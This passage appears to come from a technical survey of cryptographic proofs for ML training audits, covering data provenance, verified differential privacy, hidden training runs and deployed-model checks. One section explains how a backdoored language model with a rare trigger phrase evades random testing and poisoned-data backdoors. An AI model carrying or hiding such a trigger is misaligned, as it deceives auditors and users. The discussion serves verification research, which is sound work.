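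Sharma's thesis deals with one question about origin that cryptography can partly answer. A bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a model on stolen customer records, and wants to show this without handing the records to an auditor. Testing the model for signs that it remembers a record gives only a score. Its rate of false alarms is unknown unless someone can also train a comparison model without that record. The thesis proposes the following protocol instead:

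1. Before training, the bank computes a key for each of its records, which is a commitment to the record's features and label. It publishes a commitment to the set of keys.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment to each training record and to each feature column, then trains and proves every step.
3. For each training record, the bank proves whether its key is in the set. The auditor learns only yes or no.

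The thesis calls the bank's set "authorised", but a match counts against the trainer, because it means one of the bank's private records was in the training data.

In tests with 4,096 training records, of which 5% to 100% came from the bank, the protocol identified all of the bank's records. The tests did not include forged proofs. For a dataset of 256 records with 23 features, a training step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to verify, and the proof was about 80 KB. Each membership proof adds about 20 KB. For the full credit-card dataset of 30,000 records, Sharma estimates that each step would take 6 minutes to prove, and the membership proofs alone would total about 600 MB.

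The protocol does not yet work against a dishonest trainer, because nothing links the record commitments to the column commitments. A trainer could train on stolen data and submit harmless records for comparison. Sharma states as an assumption that the two sets of commitments match, and makes this gap the first priority for future work. The gap looks repairable. Because these commitments can be added together, the auditor could combine the record commitments with random weights and check that the result agrees with the columns at a random point. The auditor would also have to check the degree of the polynomials behind the record commitments, since a trainer could otherwise give the same record a different key.

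The comparison finds only exact copies. Each feature has 16 fractional bits, and changing a single feature by $1/65{,}536$ produces a completely different key. A thief could alter every record this way with almost no effect on the model. Even an honest trainer's records would match only if the trainer scaled the features exactly as the bank did. To detect near copies, the proof would have to measure similarity, which takes more computation and makes the result debatable. A match doesn't prove theft either, because the customer may have given the same information to both companies.

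### Putting a privacy rule into the statement

Promises about the training procedure suit proofs better than promises about where data came from, because the procedure is already in the constraints. Differential privacy is the best-developed case. A training algorithm $\mathcal A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of possible models,

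$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The usual method shortens any example's gradient that is longer than $C$ to length $C$, and adds random noise to every step. With $C=1$, the gradient $(3,4)$, whose length is 5, becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. This limits how far any single example can move the weights, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

Examining a finished model cannot confirm that the trainer followed a differentially private algorithm, because such tests establish only lower bounds on how much the model reveals (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024). Their system, *Confidential-DPproof*, instead proves that the trainer followed the algorithm. It reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=0.55$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ in about 100 hours. At this $\varepsilon$, ignoring $\delta$, one person's record can change the probability of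 any outcome by a factor of at most 1.73.

VeriDP proves each step separately and merges the proofs recursively. Every step covers the Merkle paths of the batch, the gradients, the clipping, the noise and the update. The times below are for 20 batches on one processor core:

| Network | Weights | Proving | Verification | Final proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, handwritten digits | 101,770 | 53 s | 3.2 ms | 3.9 KB |
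| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 421,642 | 218 s | 2.4 ms | 4.1 KB |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 86 min | 5.0 ms | 4.1 KB |

At the same rate, 10,000 steps of ResNet18 would take about 30 days. VeriDP's real advantages are that its proof is short and anyone can check it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also argue that a trainer in the older system could skip the noise in some steps without being detected. That does not follow from their own description, in which a single circuit contains the entire run, so omitting the noise in any step would violate the circuit's constraints.

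VeriDP also shows why the specification matters. Its formula adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the *average* of the clipped gradients, whereas the standard method adds that noise to their *sum* and then divides by the batch size. With the paper's settings, $C=10$ and $\sigma=1.1$, each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 11, while the whole average gradient has a length of at most 10. The extra noise doesn't weaken privacy, but a model trained this way would learn almost nothing. If the circuit follows the printed formula, a valid proof would certify that the model was trained by this rule.

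The privacy guarantee also needs a mathematical argument outside the proof. VeriDP generates its noise using approximate logarithms and square roots and a table of 256 angles. Unless the circuit interpolates between table entries, the sine can be off by about 0.01, far more than the rounding error of $2^{-16}$ in the paper's examples. The proof establishes that this sampler ran, but not that its output is close enough to the ideal noise for the stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to hold.

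### Runs that the proof leaves out

A proof of training shows that one run exists, but the trainer may have made many others and kept the one it preferred. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, choosing the seed in this way changed up to 13.5% of confident predictions.

VeriDP derives its seed from a private random number $k$ and a hash:

$$s=k\oplus H(\mathrm{Com}(k),\ \text{context}),$$

where $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit and the context includes the step number and the dataset commitment. After publishing the commitment to $k$, the trainer cannot change the seed. But nothing stops a trainer from trying many values of $k$ first and publishing only the commitment to the best one. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest adding public randomness to the context as an extra precaution. It is better seen as essential, and it has to appear after the trainer has committed to both $k$ and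 the data.

How much a search could weaken the noise depends on what the trainer is looking for. With 100,000 weights, choosing the best of 1,000 seeds reduces the overall length of the noise vector in one step by less than 1%. But if the trainer cares only about one direction, such as the direction in which a particular person's record pulls the weights, the best of 1,000 seeds can make the noise in that direction hundreds of times smaller than usual.

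Hidden runs also weaken a privacy guarantee even when nobody manipulates the seed, because choosing the best of several models reveals something about the data used to choose it. In the simplest bound, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so if a trainer makes 20 runs with $\varepsilon=0.55$ and publishes the best, the total is $\varepsilon=11$ and the factor of 1.73 becomes about 60,000. Tighter bounds exist for trainers who follow a fixed selection rule, but applying them requires knowing the rule. A proof can cover all 20 runs and the selection, but it takes 20 times as much computation.

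An accepted proof cannot show that the developer did no additional training runs, because a statement about committed values does not rule out a computation on another machine. Ruling that out takes either evidence about hardware, such as the network records that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, or a public register in which developers announce runs before starting them.

### From the committed model to the deployed one

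Most proofs of training cover fixed-point arithmetic, but developers train on GPUs in floating point. VeriDP allows ordinary floating-point training and then checks that the values have a consistent fixed-point representation. GPU results will usually fail constraints that require exact equality, while allowing a tolerance gives the prover some freedom to alter values at every step. The clean solution is to deploy the weights from the fixed-point run, which makes the GPU's results irrelevant.

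Developers often round the finished weights to fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. The deployed weights then no longer match the commitment, but a short additional proof, with about one range check per weight, can show that they were rounded from the committed weights.

Nothing in a proof of training obliges the company to use the committed model at all. A proof of inference closes this gap for each answer that it covers. To save computation, the company could sign every answer and prove only a random sample, provided that it learns which answers are in the sample after signing them. If customers check one answer in 1,000 and the company uses a different model for 5,000 answers, the chance of catching it is

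$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx99.3\%.$$

For a single rejected applicant, the chance is only 0.1%, so that person would need the right to demand a proof. The proved statement also has to cover whatever surrounds the model, such as hidden instructions, filters and the threshold that turns a score into a decision. Otherwise the company can change the outcome by altering those parts instead of the model.

### Low loss and good behaviour

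A proof of a model's loss on a test set is exact for that set. If the auditor drew the test cases at random after the commitment, the proven loss is also an estimate of the average loss over similar cases. For example, the error rate on 10,000 random cases is within two percentage points of the true rate with probability at least 99.9%.

A model with a low average loss can still fail on rare inputs. Suppose a language model behaves normally unless a text contains a trigger phrase, which occurs in one text in a million. If the loss on those texts rises from 2 to 20, the average rises by only 0.000018. A random test of 1,000 texts has a 0.1% chance of including the phrase. The backdoored models in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* also looked fine on test data, and a good sharpness score does not rule out every backdoor.

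A proof of the training run would rule out a backdoor that the trainer added to the weights afterwards, but not one that the model learned from poisoned records.

A proof that the loss is low, or even minimal, also does not show that the loss expresses what people want. Allen and colleagues separate a person's intention, such as stopping the car at stop signs, from the program that is supposed to carry it out. A certificate covers only the link between the program and its output. For the credit company, the loss measures agreement with past records of who repaid. Those records usually cover only people earlier lenders accepted, so a model can fit them well and still misjudge everyone else. Similarly, cross-entropy rewards a language model for predicting likely text, whether or not it is true.

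Supporters of such proofs can accept these limits and reply that an auditor rarely needs to establish that a model is good in general. Allen and colleagues argue that verified execution can provide system-level assurances that safeguards inside a model cannot. If the credit company is accused of skipping a fairness measure that is in the constraints, it can rebut the accusation with an accepted proof, without revealing any customer records.

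The commitment is also useful when the company has lied about its data. Investigators who later obtain the dataset through a court order or from an employee can compare it with the published string. The company cannot then claim to have trained on something else, because the proof ties its model to that dataset.
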